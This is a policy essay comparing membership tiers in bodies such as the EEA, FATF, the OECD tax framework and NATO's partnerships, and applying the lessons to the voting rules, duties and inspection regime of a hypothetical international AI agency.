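Organisations often suspend a partner without using a written procedure. After the Taliban took power in 2021, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) stopped inviting Afghanistan's government to its summits, although the country kept its observer status on paper. This was quick and avoided an argument, but it set no condition that Afghanistan could meet to be invited back.

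CERN dealt with Russia more formally. In March 2022 its Council suspended Russia's observer status because of the invasion of Ukraine. CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia ran for fixed terms, and in December 2023 the Council confirmed it would let the agreement expire in November 2024, which gave scientists at Russian institutes almost a year to move or finish their work. Fixed terms make it easier to end a relationship because nobody has to prove a breach. They also let members drop an unpopular partner that has done nothing wrong, so a state that opens its data centres to inspectors should get a longer term than one that only attends meetings.

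An AI agency will sometimes need to act within hours, for example if an associate's officials leak a method for attacking water systems. The head of the agency could immediately suspend the state's access to confidential material for up to 60 days. The board would then hear the state's case and vote on whether to continue the suspension, which would end automatically if the board did not vote. A state with powerful allies could regain access by having them delay the meeting, so the rules should let any five members force a vote.

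Suspension should remove benefits and leave duties in place. North Korea withdrew from the IAEA in June 1994, during a dispute over inspections, but the IAEA maintained that the country's safeguards agreement was still in force because it was a separate treaty. If an AI agency put inspection duties inside its associate agreement and then suspended the whole agreement, it would lose its right to inspect the state when it trusted that state least. If the duties stayed in force, the state might still refuse to admit inspectors, but it would be breaching the agreement by doing so.

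## Whether lower tiers become a second class

The main criticism of lower tiers is that they create a second class of states, which must follow rules they cannot vote on and have no real way to move up to a tier where they could. A state in good standing could end up permanently in much the same position as a suspended associate, which keeps its duties and loses its benefits but has usually done something to deserve it.

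A state with fewer rights than a full member is not second-class for that reason alone if it also has fewer duties. An OECD Participant can decline any decision it had no part in, and Switzerland could have joined the UN whenever its voters changed their minds, so neither arrangement is obviously unfair.

Rules can bind a state in practice as well as in law. If foreign banks stop dealing with a country because it ignores a standard, its government will probably adopt the standard even if no treaty requires it to. A real route to a higher tier also has to offer more than permission to apply, which is all India now has at the International Energy Agency.

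Some people call a lower tier unjust because citizens of the countries in it live under rules that nobody they elected helped to make. Some call it unstable because they expect those countries to leave or found a rival body. Either complaint can be true of a tier without the other.

### How Norway takes over EU law

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein belong to the European Economic Area (EEA) but not to the EU. The EEA agreement gives them access to the EU's single market and requires them to accept the EU rules it covers, as Nordic Labour Journal's *EEA report reignites Norway's EU debate* explains. The agreement has been in force since January 1994 and excludes most farming and fisheries policy.

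A new EU rule reaches Norway in four steps:

1. The EU adopts the rule. Norway has no vote among the EU's governments and no members in the European Parliament.
2. The EU and the three states agree in a joint committee to add the rule to the EEA agreement, sometimes with changes to fit their institutions.
3. Norway puts the rule into its own law. Its parliament must consent if this requires new legislation or money, or if the rule is particularly important.
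4. A surveillance authority that the three states share checks that they comply, and a separate court hears disputes.

Norway can formally refuse at the second step, but the EU may then suspend the related part of the agreement. In 2011 the Norwegian government announced that it would refuse a directive on postal services, but a new government dropped the refusal two years later.

Norway's best chance to influence a rule comes before the EU adopts it. Norwegian officials can send early comments, sit in some of the European Commission's expert groups and work at the Commission on loan. Norway also takes part in 32 of the EU's 48 agencies, which help to develop EU law. These details come from the Norwegian Government's *The Committee's main findings, assessments and recommendations*, the English summary of an official review by an appointed committee, delivered in April 2024. The committee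 thought the agencies had given Norway new ways to exert influence. It also found that Norway has the most influence when its interests match those of EU countries and no EU country has a significant conflicting interest. Norway therefore has the least influence when EU countries disagree with it, which is also when it would most need a vote.

An earlier review, published by the EEA Review Committee in January 2012, described the agreement as a compromise with a surplus of benefits and a deficit of "co-determination", meaning a share in the decisions. The 2024 committee agreed and called the lack of political influence "a growing democratic problem". In a University of Oslo article (2024), Guri Rosén, who led the committee's secretariat, called this democratic problem persistent but also said that the agreement had served Norway well.

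The problem is growing because the EU keeps adding rules. Norway now has almost 100 other agreements with the EU, and some of its officials described the volume of new law to the committee as a legislative tsunami. Norway also has a large backlog of EU rules that are not yet in the EEA agreement. Delaying them used to give Norway some flexibility, but the EU now accepts delay less readily and, according to Norway's foreign minister, increasingly links the backlog to other issues Norway cares about.

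Norwegians have nevertheless kept the agreement. More than three-quarters of their parliament approved it in 1992, parties that support it have won a clear majority at every election since, and polls show fairly stable public support.

Norway's governments negotiated entry to the EU twice, but voters rejected the terms in 1972 and 1994. The country can also leave the EEA with twelve months' notice. Norwegians ought to have a say in the EU rules they follow, but it is hard to call Norway second-class when it could probably get a vote by applying to join.

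That defence gets weaker with time. Norway's parliament accepted far fewer rules in 1992 than bind the country now, and hardly any Norwegian under 50 has voted directly on EU membership. The defence would weaken faster for an AI agency that automatically applied new rules to its associates, because rules about AI will need frequent revision.

### The Financial Action Task Force and its lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has about 40 members, including the United States, China and India. Most other countries belong to one of nine regional bodies that apply the same standards, and the whole network covers more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FATF (2025). A jurisdiction is usually a country but can be a territory with its own financial laws, such as the Cayman Islands.

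FATF's members make the main decisions at plenary meetings. In June 2026, for example, they changed a standard so that sanctions would not block humanitarian aid, and they approved the priorities of the incoming British presidency (FATF, 2026). The regional bodies can attend and speak for the countries in them, so non-member countries have some voice.

Evaluators then check each country's laws and how well they work. If they find serious weaknesses, the FATF may put the country on a public "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. The worst cases go on a shorter "black list." The FATF cannot fine anyone, but banks and investors read the lists.

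Most countries on the grey list have been outside the FATF, and many have been poor. Croatia, Mali and Tanzania came off it in June 2025 after inspectors visited them (FATF, 2025). Some members, including Iceland, Türkiye and South Africa, have also been on the list, but no G7 country has. Rich countries tend to have better-staffed regulators, which explains some of the difference, but they also helped to decide what counts as good regulation. In October 2024 the members changed their criteria so that fewer of the least developed countries would face a review that could lead to listing.

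*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), by the International Monetary Fund economists Kida and Paetzold, estimates that gray-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Their method tries to isolate the effect of the list, which is difficult because a government that supervises its banks badly may also be frightening investors in other ways. Few finance ministers would risk being listed even if the true effect were a quarter as large.

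A country cannot avoid this by leaving, because the FATF can list jurisdictions that belong to none of its bodies. Complying with the standards does not earn a country a vote either. A new member must be strategically important, which depends partly on the size of its economy and financial sector, so Barbados could meet every standard and still be too small to join.

Since 2024 the FATF has invited a few countries from the regional bodies to attend as guests. The first were the Cayman Islands and Senegal, which could take part directly in plenaries and working groups for a year (Cayman Finance, 2024). Jamaica and Nigeria followed for three plenaries from October 2025 (FATF, 2025). O'Donoghue reported in *FATF adds Barbados, Namibia and Thailand to its 'Guest Initiative'* that these three countries took their places in October 2026 and sit under their own flags.

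The guest seats are probably worth having. The first four guests had all been on the grey list within the previous few years, so they could tell the members what being listed was like. But guests serve for only one year and have no vote. The FATF has seated just seven of them in three years, and around 160 jurisdictions in the network are not members. Even at three a year, giving each of them one turn would take more than 50 years.

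The charge of second-class treatment applies more to the FATF than to the EEA. The FATF's standards may still be good. A country with careless banks makes crime easier everywhere, which is a reason to have common standards and to press countries to follow them, but it does not explain why about 40 members should write them.

An AI agency might well publish a list of its own, naming countries where a developer could train a dangerous model unnoticed. If chip makers then stopped selling to those countries, the list would bind states that had never joined. The agency should at least let any state that could be listed help write the criteria, and hear that state's case before publishing its name.

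### Equal status in the tax negotiations

The obvious remedy is to let everyone in. In 2016 the OECD did this for its work on corporate tax by creating the Inclusive Framework. The members work on rules to stop companies from moving their profits on paper to low-tax countries. All of them take part "on an equal footing" and decide by consensus.

Christensen, Hearson and Randriamanalina (2020), in *At the Table, Off the Menu?*, tested that promise through 48 interviews with negotiators, policymakers and others involved in the talks. The framework then had 137 members, 100 more than the OECD. The paper found that lower-income countries had gained much less influence than one would expect from the size of the membership, although they had made modest progress.

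Most of the obstacles were practical. Meetings were frequent, fast-paced and held in Paris, and the OECD did not routinely translate documents in time. According to a summary of the study by Christensen and colleagues, many countries had never intended to shape the standards and joined for technical help or prestige, or because the EU coerced them. A country that rejects the framework's minimum standards can end up on the EU's list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions.

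Between 2015 and 2019, countries outside both the OECD and the G20 made up 67% of the membership but only 11% of the people attending the working parties, where experts draft the rules. A delegate from a small country might follow several committees at once and read the papers on the plane.

Lower-income countries did sometimes get their way. Christensen and colleagues identified four routes to success:

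- They joined a campaign that stronger states were already running.
- OECD staff or others anticipated what they needed.
- They formed coalitions.
- They sent individual experts whom the other negotiators respected.

The last two routes were combined in 2018, in a dispute over how to tax a foreign company's local branch. The OECD's preferred method could leave less profit for the host country to tax, and its new guidance seemed likely to spread that method. African officials had agreed a position in advance through the African Tax Administration Forum, a regional body. They withheld their consent when the working party was about to approve the text. The final version states that the guidance does not extend the method to countries that have not adopted it. A smaller developed country had raised the same objection earlier but given up.

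This was a narrow victory over one passage, but it would have been much harder to win without formal equality. Observers could have made the same argument, but the members could have approved the text over their objections.

In 2021, 136 jurisdictions agreed on new rules for taxing large technology companies and on a global minimum tax. Hearson's *Imposing Standards* reports that many lower-income countries were frustrated by how little they had influenced the result. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka did not join the agreement.

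The minimum tax also shows that a powerful member can win concessions from a body of equals. If a large company pays less than 15% on its profits in one country, the rules let other countries collect the difference. The United States objected to other governments taxing its companies this way, and in 2025 it threatened to retaliate. In January 2026 the framework's 147 members agreed on a new package. It effectively exempts American multinationals from most of the minimum tax rules, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026). The exemption is open to companies based in any country that meets certain conditions, but RSM noted that only the United States met them at the time.

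The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* emphasises that countries keep the first right to tax income earned in their territory. This does protect a developing country that hosts an American factory. Still, the other 146 members would be unlikely to agree to such an exemption for Zambia.

### The move to the UN

By then many governments were negotiating at the United Nations. In December 2022 Nigeria, on behalf of the African Group, proposed a UN resolution to start talks on more inclusive tax cooperation (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 10–19 November 2025*, 2025). Two years later the General Assembly approved terms for negotiating a convention by 119 votes to 9, with 43 abstentions. According to EY (2025), the nine were Argentina, Australia, Britain, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. UN records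 show that the United States had complained earlier that the work would duplicate negotiations elsewhere.

The UN tax negotiating committee met in February 2025 to set its rules. The United States withdrew on the first day and promised to oppose the result, according to PwC's *UN kicks off negotiations on international tax cooperation; US withdraws* (2025). France, Italy, Malta, Britain and the Czech Republic then proposed that the committee decide by consensus. They lost by 98 votes to 42, according to *Unpacking the first organizational session of the UNTC*, by the campaign group Center for Economic and Social Rights.

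Under consensus, a small country in the Inclusive Framework has a veto that it may not dare to use, while rich countries in the UN committee could have used theirs comfortably. The committee chose to seek consensus and vote if that fails. EY (2025) reported that a simple majority is generally enough but that the substance of a protocol needs two-thirds. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–6 February 2025* (2025) gives a two-thirds threshold for every matter of substance.

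Governments are negotiating three texts: a framework convention, a protocol on taxing cross-border services and a protocol on tax disputes. They discussed the first drafts of both protocols in New York in August 2026. Eurodad, a European network of campaign groups, welcomed progress on the convention in *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) but complained that it still lacked provisions for taxing multinational companies fairly. The chairs of the talks released a revised convention on 16 November, according to *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*, from the Center for Economic and Social Rights.

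The sixth negotiating session opened in Nairobi on 30 November and runs until 10 December. Three more will follow in 2027 before the texts go to the General Assembly that September, according to *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026). On the second day, Kenya presented a new article on the right to tax on behalf of the African Group. Sierra Leone said that the article on very rich people "ensures effective discussion about taxation" instead of effective taxation. Norway, France and Switzerland worried that new rules on sharing information would duplicate existing ones, and Nigeria replied that many countries were outside the existing arrangements. Tax Justice Network, another campaign group, reported these exchanges in its live updates, *UN tax convention*.

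Lower-income countries clearly have more control over the agenda at the UN tax talks in Nairobi than they had at the OECD in Paris, but it is uncertain whether this will bring them more tax revenue. A convention binds only the states that ratify it. The United States, home to many of the largest multinationals, has left the talks and may ignore whatever rules the majority adopts, however good they are.

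The countries that moved to the UN were already full and equal members of the Inclusive Framework, so an AI agency cannot prevent this kind of revolt just by abolishing its lower tiers. Governments may still leave if equal status changes too little for them, especially when a body like WAICO is trying to attract states that feel left out elsewhere.

### When associates have influence

These three cases make states without much formal power look rather passive. Hofmann, Andreska and colleagues (2023), in *Porous organizational boundaries and associated states*, argue that researchers have overlooked what such states do. They studied the African Union (AU), NATO and the Organization of American States (OAS), using founding documents, association agreements, official reports, press releases and some interviews. They then sorted the associated states that make lasting contributions into three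 types:

- **Payrollers** give money, troops or equipment for general use and let the organisation decide how to use them.
- **Sponsors** pay for particular projects and attach conditions.
- **Advisers** contribute expertise, such as technical standards or training.

The table counts the states that Hofmann and colleagues placed in each group in 2022.

| Organisation | Associated states | Payrollers | Sponsors | Advisers | Share that contributed |
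|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU | 88 | 15 | 11 | 8 | 39% |
| NATO | 40 | 13 | 3 | 7 | 58% |
| OAS | 70 | 3 | 17 | 1 | 30% |

Some of the contributions were larger than those of most full members. Australia gave US$680 million to a NATO fund for the Afghan army, more than any NATO member except Germany. Sweden provided almost 3% of the OAS budget in 2021, more than all but five of the organisation's members.

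Sponsors have used their money to change what organisations do. Swedish money helped the OAS turn a pilot project in Guatemala into a full programme that trained civil society groups. The OAS had previously worked mainly with governments, and some members disliked the change. Switzerland, which has no vote at NATO, helped lead a NATO fund against corruption in defence ministries and had a large say in its design. Spain gave the AU money for Spanish priorities, such as counterterrorism and migration, and persuaded it to make Spanish an official language, although only one AU member has Spanish as an official language.

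This is good evidence that a state can have influence without a vote, but much weaker evidence that most associates do. Hofmann and colleagues discuss the biggest contributors, which are the most likely to have influence, and they found that about 60% of the associations they studied involved no lasting contribution. Contributing also does not guarantee influence. Australia could check how the Afghan fund spent its money, but it could not set the fund's priorities.

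Not all the contributors were rich. Mongolia, Moldova and Georgia appear among NATO's payrollers, and Ecuador and Colombia among the AU's advisers. New Zealand is rich but gives the AU very little money. It helps to produce the handbook that explains how the AU works, which is useful because about half the staff are on short contracts. Estonia helped the AU to plan training in digital government. A small country can matter if it has something the organisation lacks, but one with neither money nor specialists has little to offer except its compliance.

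A bigger difficulty with using these cases to defend lower tiers is that Sweden and Spain have influence without the duties of members, which is close to the opposite of being second-class. OAS rules do not bind Sweden, and AU rules do not bind Spain. People in the member states are more likely to have a grievance, because their organisation has to please its donors. Spain's current plan for Africa states that its African partners do not take part in designing it.

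A rich state that refuses inspection might offer to pay for an AI agency's incident database on condition that the staff spend less time on inspections. The agency should either take the money for general use only or decline it. It could accept expertise more freely than money. An associate with ten good evaluators would probably shape the agency's tests more than a full member with none, and the agency could pay for poorer associates to train their own.

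### Could a second-class seat still be worth having?

Defenders of lower tiers often reply that outsiders would face the rules anyway. This is a strong argument. A Norwegian firm that sells machines in Germany would have to meet EU safety standards even if Norway left the EEA. In tax, *Global Rules, Local Realities* (Hearson, Heitmüller and Dierich, 2026) found that countries usually adopt OECD-style rules because they want investment and because those rules dominate, even when they fit local needs badly. The study compares Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, Uganda and Zambia, according to the ICTD, the research centre that ran the project. A government that will end up with the rules anyway is better off with a chance to comment on them.

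But this reply covers only rules that would affect the state even if it had not joined the tier. The EEA agreement also limits the subsidies that Norwegian authorities can give to businesses at home, and those limits apply because Norway signed it. Similarly, an AI company that sells to customers in member states might have to meet the agency's standards wherever it is based, but inspectors could enter its country's data centres only if the government had agreed. Members also should not use this reply to excuse pressure they created themselves. Countries outside the FATF, for example, face pressure to meet its standards because the FATF publishes the lists.

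Some states prefer to keep their distance, as Norway, Switzerland and NATO's neutral partners have for decades. The Norwegian Government reported that when its foreign minister received the 2024 review, he said it clearly showed that the EEA offered more advantages than less binding agreements would. The review committee had looked at some other countries' agreements with the EU, but nobody had asked it to assess alternatives for Norway, and it did not. Norwegian voters may well prefer the current arrangement without having been shown the alternatives.

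A state's choice is also better evidence of its preferences when it had other good options. Serbia had ties to both NATO and the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance led by Russia. In September 2020, under pressure from NATO members over its Russian ties, it suspended military exercises with all its partners. Serbia kept its distance from both sides partly because it preferred to and partly because its remaining options were worse.

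The last reply is that a vote may be worth very little. The minimum tax supports this, as does the absence of a delegate who could not afford the flight to Paris. A government might reasonably swap a vote it cannot use for two trained specialists and a translator. But in the dispute over branch profits, African experts won because they had both the skill to find the dangerous passage and the formal power to hold up the text. A state that lacks specialists can train some in a few years, but one that lacks a vote has to wait for the members to grant it.

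### A test for any tier

These cases suggest four questions that a drafter can ask about any tier:

1. Which rules bind the state, in law or in practice?
2. Which of those can it vote on or refuse?
3. If it dislikes the rest, can it leave at a cost it can bear?
4. Can it reach a tier with a vote by meeting conditions within its own control?

A tier is second-class if its holders must follow important rules without a vote or a usable right to refuse them, and they can't leave or move to a higher tier. If they can leave or move up, they have some protection, though the tier may still be unfair in places. The table applies the questions to five positions.

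| Position | What binds it | What it can vote on or refuse | Can it leave? | Can it rise? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Participant | Only decisions it accepts | Can refuse all of them | Yes, with notice | Sometimes | A lower tier, but not second-class |
| India as an IEA associate | No firm duties | No vote on the Governing Board | Yes | Not under the present treaty | Blocked, but not second-class |
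| Norway in the EEA | Most single market law | No vote; can refuse, at a price | Yes, at a high cost | Probably, if voters agree | A rule-taker by choice |
| Small country outside the FATF | FATF standards, through the lists | Nothing, apart from a voice through its regional body | No | No | Second-class |
| Low-income member of the Inclusive Framework | Tax standards, partly through outside pressure | Everything, on paper | Only by risking the EU's list | Already at the top | Equal in form, weak in practice |

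The last row shows a limit of the test. A body that gave every state a vote would pass even if it held all its meetings in an expensive city at three days' notice. The drafter should therefore check whether a government with two AI officials could use each voting right.

The second question also needs some judgement, because rules differ in importance. If an associate could vote on 40 reporting formats but had no say in the inspection of its data centres, a simple count would overstate its influence. It is better to start with the one or two duties that would burden the state most.

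The test does not predict whether a tier will last. The EEA has lasted more than 30 years even though its members outside the EU have no vote on its rules. The FATF's arrangement lasts partly because nobody can get out of it. The Inclusive Framework gave all its members equal status, but many of them started building an alternative within seven years. Dissatisfied states seem to threaten an organisation only when they have somewhere else to go, so a lack of complaints from a lower tier is poor evidence that the tier is fair.

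The answers can also change while the text of an agreement stays the same. Suppose an associate of an AI agency agrees only to report its chip imports each year and can leave at any time. Five years later, the member states that make the chips stop selling them to any country that refuses inspections. The associate now has to accept inspections or lose its supply. The agency should ask the four questions again every few years, and the associates themselves should answer the third.

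## A worked set of tiers for an AI agency

An imaginary agency of 60 states, with 12 full members, 28 associates and 20 observers, illustrates how these choices fit together. The design is not a recommendation. The founders reserved most full seats for states with frontier developers or essential chip suppliers, because frontier states would probably demand it. This decision causes some of the design's problems.

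| | Full member | Associate | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry condition | Accepts every duty, and either has a frontier developer or an essential chip supplier, or has lent the agency three evaluators for four years as an associate; 9 of the 12 full members approve | Accepts the associate duties; 7 of the 12 full members approve | Promises to act on urgent warnings and report serious incidents; needs nobody's approval |
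| Voice | Speaks and proposes agenda items in every body | The same, except in closed sessions | Speaks when the chair allows it |
| Vote | On everything | On technical standards, and on inspection rules if it has an inspected site | None |
| Duties | All of them, scaled to what it has | Declares its compute, reports chip imports and incidents, follows the standards, accepts inspection of any site with 5,000 H100-equivalents or more | Only its two promises |
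| Yearly fee | A share of the remaining budget, based on national income | €500,000, or less for a poor state | None |
| Benefits | Free training, and compute according to need | Training for a fee, compute up to the value of its fee, detailed incident reports | Urgent warnings, fixes and public summaries |
| Confidential results | Yes, if it passes the security test | Yes, if it passes the test and works on that evaluation | Only those about models from its own developers |
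| Review date | Every four years | Every four years, and whenever it approves a site above the limit | Every two years |
| Exit | Twelve months' notice; inspections continue for two more years | The same | At any time |

The 5,000 limit comes from the small-compute protocol. If the agency spent €140 million a year, the associates would pay at most a tenth of it. The founders would probably have to adjust the associates' benefits after a year or two so that they attract reluctant states without tempting full members to switch to associate status.

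### The voting arithmetic

If only the 12 full members vote and a decision needs two-thirds of them, 8 states can bind all 12 and the 28 associates, 40 states in total. Decisions do not bind observers.

Suppose the founders let associates vote on technical standards, such as the format for reporting test results. Two-thirds of 40 votes is 26.7, so a standard needs 27, and the 28 associates could pass one even if every full member opposed it. Nearly all the associates would have to agree for that to happen. A more likely problem is that 22 associates and 5 full members outvote the other 7 full members, who may include every state with a frontier developer.

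A second requirement, that at least 7 of the 12 full members also vote in favour, prevents both outcomes.

| Voting rule for standards | Who can pass one alone | Who can block one |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of the 12 full members | 8 full members | 5 full members |
| 27 of all 40 | 27 associates | Any 14 states |
| 27 of all 40, including 7 full members | Neither group | 6 full members, or any 14 states |

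Under the last rule, full members can no longer write standards by themselves. Even if all 12 agree, they need 15 associates, and if only 7 agree, they need 20. Associates gain a veto, since 14 of them can block a standard, but they lose the power to impose one on the full members.

A state's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power, as *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) explains for the International Monetary Fund. One simple measure of power is the chance that a state's vote decides the result if every state votes by tossing a coin. If a decision needs 27 of 40 votes and nothing else, that chance is 1.48% for every state. The second requirement cuts it to 1.28% for an associate, a loss of about 14%, and raises it very slightly, to 1.49%, for a full member.

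However, real states do not vote at random, and full members would often vote together. The requirement protects them best when they do. It guards them against a rare but serious defeat, to the disadvantage of the associates.

Other organisations already use two-part voting rules. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough survey written with an AI project in mind, most laws in the Council of the EU need the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. The International Seabed Authority's council divides states into four groups by their interest in seabed mining. An important decision needs two-thirds of all votes and no majority against it in any group.

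#### What frontier states might demand

If three of the 12 full members have frontier developers, the other nine can still outvote them. The United States and China would probably want more protection.

The research organisation Forethought has drafted a plan that gives the United States much more. It would set up a joint project, "Intelsat for AGI", to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and eight other founders would share 15%. Other states and companies could buy another 23% of the shares, though only states could vote. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

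The United States could therefore block any decision, but it would need the support of five of the other eight founders to pass a major one. The draft treaty attached to the plan leaves out the requirement for founders' support, so the United States could join with later investors holding 15% and overrule all eight.

Intelsat, which ran a global satellite network from 1964, had a useful rule for deadlocks. Forethought's survey reports that important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which required some European support. For some decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5% after 60 days so that the Europeans could not block them indefinitely. An AI agency could similarly lower the requirement for urgent corrections to a standard from 7 full members to 5 after 60 days.

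### Five states in the design

#### A state with no large compute

This state accepts every duty because the small-compute protocol suspends most of them, but it becomes only an associate because it has no frontier developer or chip supplier. It would rightly object that it has accepted everything a full member accepts but has no vote on the budget or on new members, and this is the weakest part of the design.

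The state can earn a full seat by lending the agency three evaluators for four years. A government with ten AI specialists would give up almost a third of them, so the agency should pay the evaluators' salaries and count people it has trained toward the three. Four full members could still vote the application down. Under the test for second-class status, the state's position is therefore acceptable only if full members normally approve applicants that have lent the evaluators.

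#### A host of foreign data centres

The host also becomes an associate, with inspections at its one large site and light duties elsewhere. It can vote on the inspection rules, but its vote may not protect it.

Suppose six associates host inspected sites. They and the full members cast 18 votes, and a change needs 12. The full members can supply those alone, so a host's vote matters only when they disagree. The hosts would probably ask for a second requirement, that at least three of the six agree to any change.

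The full members would have a good reason to refuse, because four hosts could keep the old rules in place even if a new type of chip made the old inspections useless. A fair compromise would let the hosts delay a change for six months but not block it.

#### A supplier of essential chip equipment

The Netherlands would be a full member from the start. It has no frontier developer in this example, but the Dutch company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need. Forethought's plan also includes the Netherlands among the founders, along with Germany, Japan and South Korea, because these countries could withhold equipment that AI development depends on.

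The supplier would worry most about its exports. The eight other full members could vote to stop sales to states that refuse inspections, and the supplier would lose most of the revenue. It would want either a veto over restrictions on its exports or compensation for the lost sales. Compensation is better for the agency, because a veto would let the supplier limit how strict the agency can be in order to protect one company's sales.

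Taiwan is a harder case because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but many governments do not recognise it as a state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points to a precedent. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement that also includes the United States. A similar arrangement could cover its chip factories, though Taiwan could fairly object to accepting full inspections without a seat in the agency.

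#### A frontier developer that refuses inspection

This state cannot be an associate, because associates must accept inspection of their large sites. It becomes an observer and can also sign an individual agreement, for example to give notice before its companies release a dangerous model.

It would object to having no vote on standards its companies must meet to sell abroad. Some full members would want to waive the inspections and let it in as an associate. One vote in 40 would do little harm, but the six hosts would soon ask for the same exemption.

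Scher and colleagues would instead deny AI chips to states that stay outside, and Forethought would cut off trade in AI with countries that train frontier models without permission. Both plans assume the United States is inside the coalition. This pressure might well succeed against a small country that imports its chips. If the United States refused inspection, the other members would have very little to withhold from it.

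#### A state that the members distrust

A state with a frontier developer might accept every duty but win only 5 of the 12 votes. Full membership requires 9 and associate status requires 7, so the state would become an observer. It could still sign an inspection agreement, but it would be opening its data centres under rules it cannot vote on, with no way to earn promotion. That is second-class status, and the state would be sensible to decline.

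The agency could make the offer fairer by giving every inspected state, whatever its tier, a vote on the inspection rules and a date for the next vote on its application. If it doesn't, other organisations will admit these states. In June 2026, for example, the IAEA's Board passed a resolution against Iran. The next month Iran signed the WAICO agreement, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

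Better hardware might reduce the need for trust. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove what the chip has been doing. Two rival blocs could each supply one, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs did not match. Both sides would still have to trust the casing that protects the processors. The method would help with inspections, but it would not make anyone willing to share confidential test results with a rival.

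### One class of member with scaled duties

The simplest alternative design makes all 40 states full members and scales their duties to their resources. Any decision needs 27 of the 40 votes. The state without large compute no longer has grounds for complaint, and the host has the same vote as every other member.

The three frontier states have a bigger complaint, since they would need 11 allies to block anything. Founders could also require two of the three to agree, but this would recreate an upper tier under another name. One precedent is discouraging. According to Forethought's survey, the United States wanted weighted voting at the Seabed Authority, did not get it and stayed out.

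WAICO is the nearest existing example of a single class. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, describes rules in its founding agreement that the official announcements leave out. Any state may apply, and the only entry criterion in the agreement is approval by WAICO's Council. Dues follow the Universal Postal Union's system of contribution classes, with allowance for a state's ability to pay. The Council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum.

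If all 38 signatories ratify, 26 make a quorum, and 18 votes can then decide a question for all of them. Abstentions would lower the number of votes needed. Magliveras also points out that the agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so two states could form a quorum while most signatories were still waiting for their parliaments to approve it. Whichever design they choose, founders of an AI agency should require more ratifications, or the first few states to ratify will write the detailed rules.

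Open membership may also make strict safety duties harder to agree on. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) scored 15 AI governance bodies and texts, giving higher scores for emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, and lower scores for emphasis on rights and safety. The four that select members by shared values scored between −1.5 and −1, while the four open to every state scored between 0 and 2. The sample is small, the scores are judgements about founding documents, and WAICO's score predates its treaty. The pattern may also reflect who founded each body more than who could join.

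A single class of membership works best if frontier states will accept being outvoted, or if the agency mostly writes standards and never carries out inspections. It also depends on small states being able to use their votes. Even at the UN, where every state is a member, involvement in AI initiatives varies with diplomatic capacity, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

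### A small club with no tiers

The other alternative is to keep the 12 full members and admit nobody else. Eight votes would decide every question, and the agency would not have to consult associates, train them or trust them with secrets. But it would lose the chip import reports of 28 states and the right to inspect the sites they host.

Scher and colleagues propose an even smaller core. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could expand later, and would decide by consensus. Other states would join the agreement but have no vote. In an emergency, the head of the council's technical body could change the limits on AI training immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both powers approved it. Few bodies with 40 voting members could move that fast, but a disagreement between the two powers would block any new decision.

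The other parties would accept far heavier obligations than the associates in the illustration. They would have to put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility, a limit about 300 times lower than the illustration's 5,000. A university with 300 H100-equivalents would be covered. In return, only council members would pay for the regular budget. Scher and colleagues expect that the two powers could persuade or pressure nearly every other country to join, but concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

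A club could also form without the two superpowers. eva b, a writer on the forum LessWrong, summarises a proposal for middle powers to make a binding agreement against superintelligence before the superpowers cooperate. The middle powers might agree more quickly, but would start with only a small share of the world's AI compute.

Proposals for small clubs tend to reintroduce lower tiers of membership. Scher and colleagues would let the council invite chosen states to its debates and show them sensitive information, which is close to associate status. Forethought's plan would give shares and other benefits to non-members "in good standing". One reader objected that people outside the core would be ruled by countries in which they had no vote. Forethought accepts that its founding group is unjust to most of the world but thinks it may be the only feasible one.

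A small club works best if frontier AI stays in a few countries that also control the supply of chips, and if a decision is urgent. It works less well as developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute, because the cooperation of more outsiders then matters and the club has given them little reason to offer it. A small club may work better as a first stage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes starting with joint testing by national institutes and leaving trial audits of data centres until the fifth phase, when the agency would need the host countries' cooperation.

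The tiered design is better than the simpler designs only if frontier states reject equal votes and the agency also needs something that other states control, such as data centres or trade records.

### Signs of failure in the first five years

Most of the signs would show up in records the agency already keeps. Each sign could also have a harmless explanation, which the staff should check before the members change the rules.

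| Sign | What it may mean | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 30 of the 40 states usually vote on standards | Associates think their votes are pointless | The standards concern equipment that few countries have |
| Full members reject an associate that has lent its evaluators for four years | The route to a full seat is not real | It failed the security test and knows what to fix |
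| A full member with a frontier developer steps down to associate | Associate terms are too generous, or full duties too heavy | Its developer has closed or moved abroad |
| Full members call more and more standards "policy", so associates cannot vote on them | Full members are taking back the power they shared | The new standards really do decide who gets inspected |
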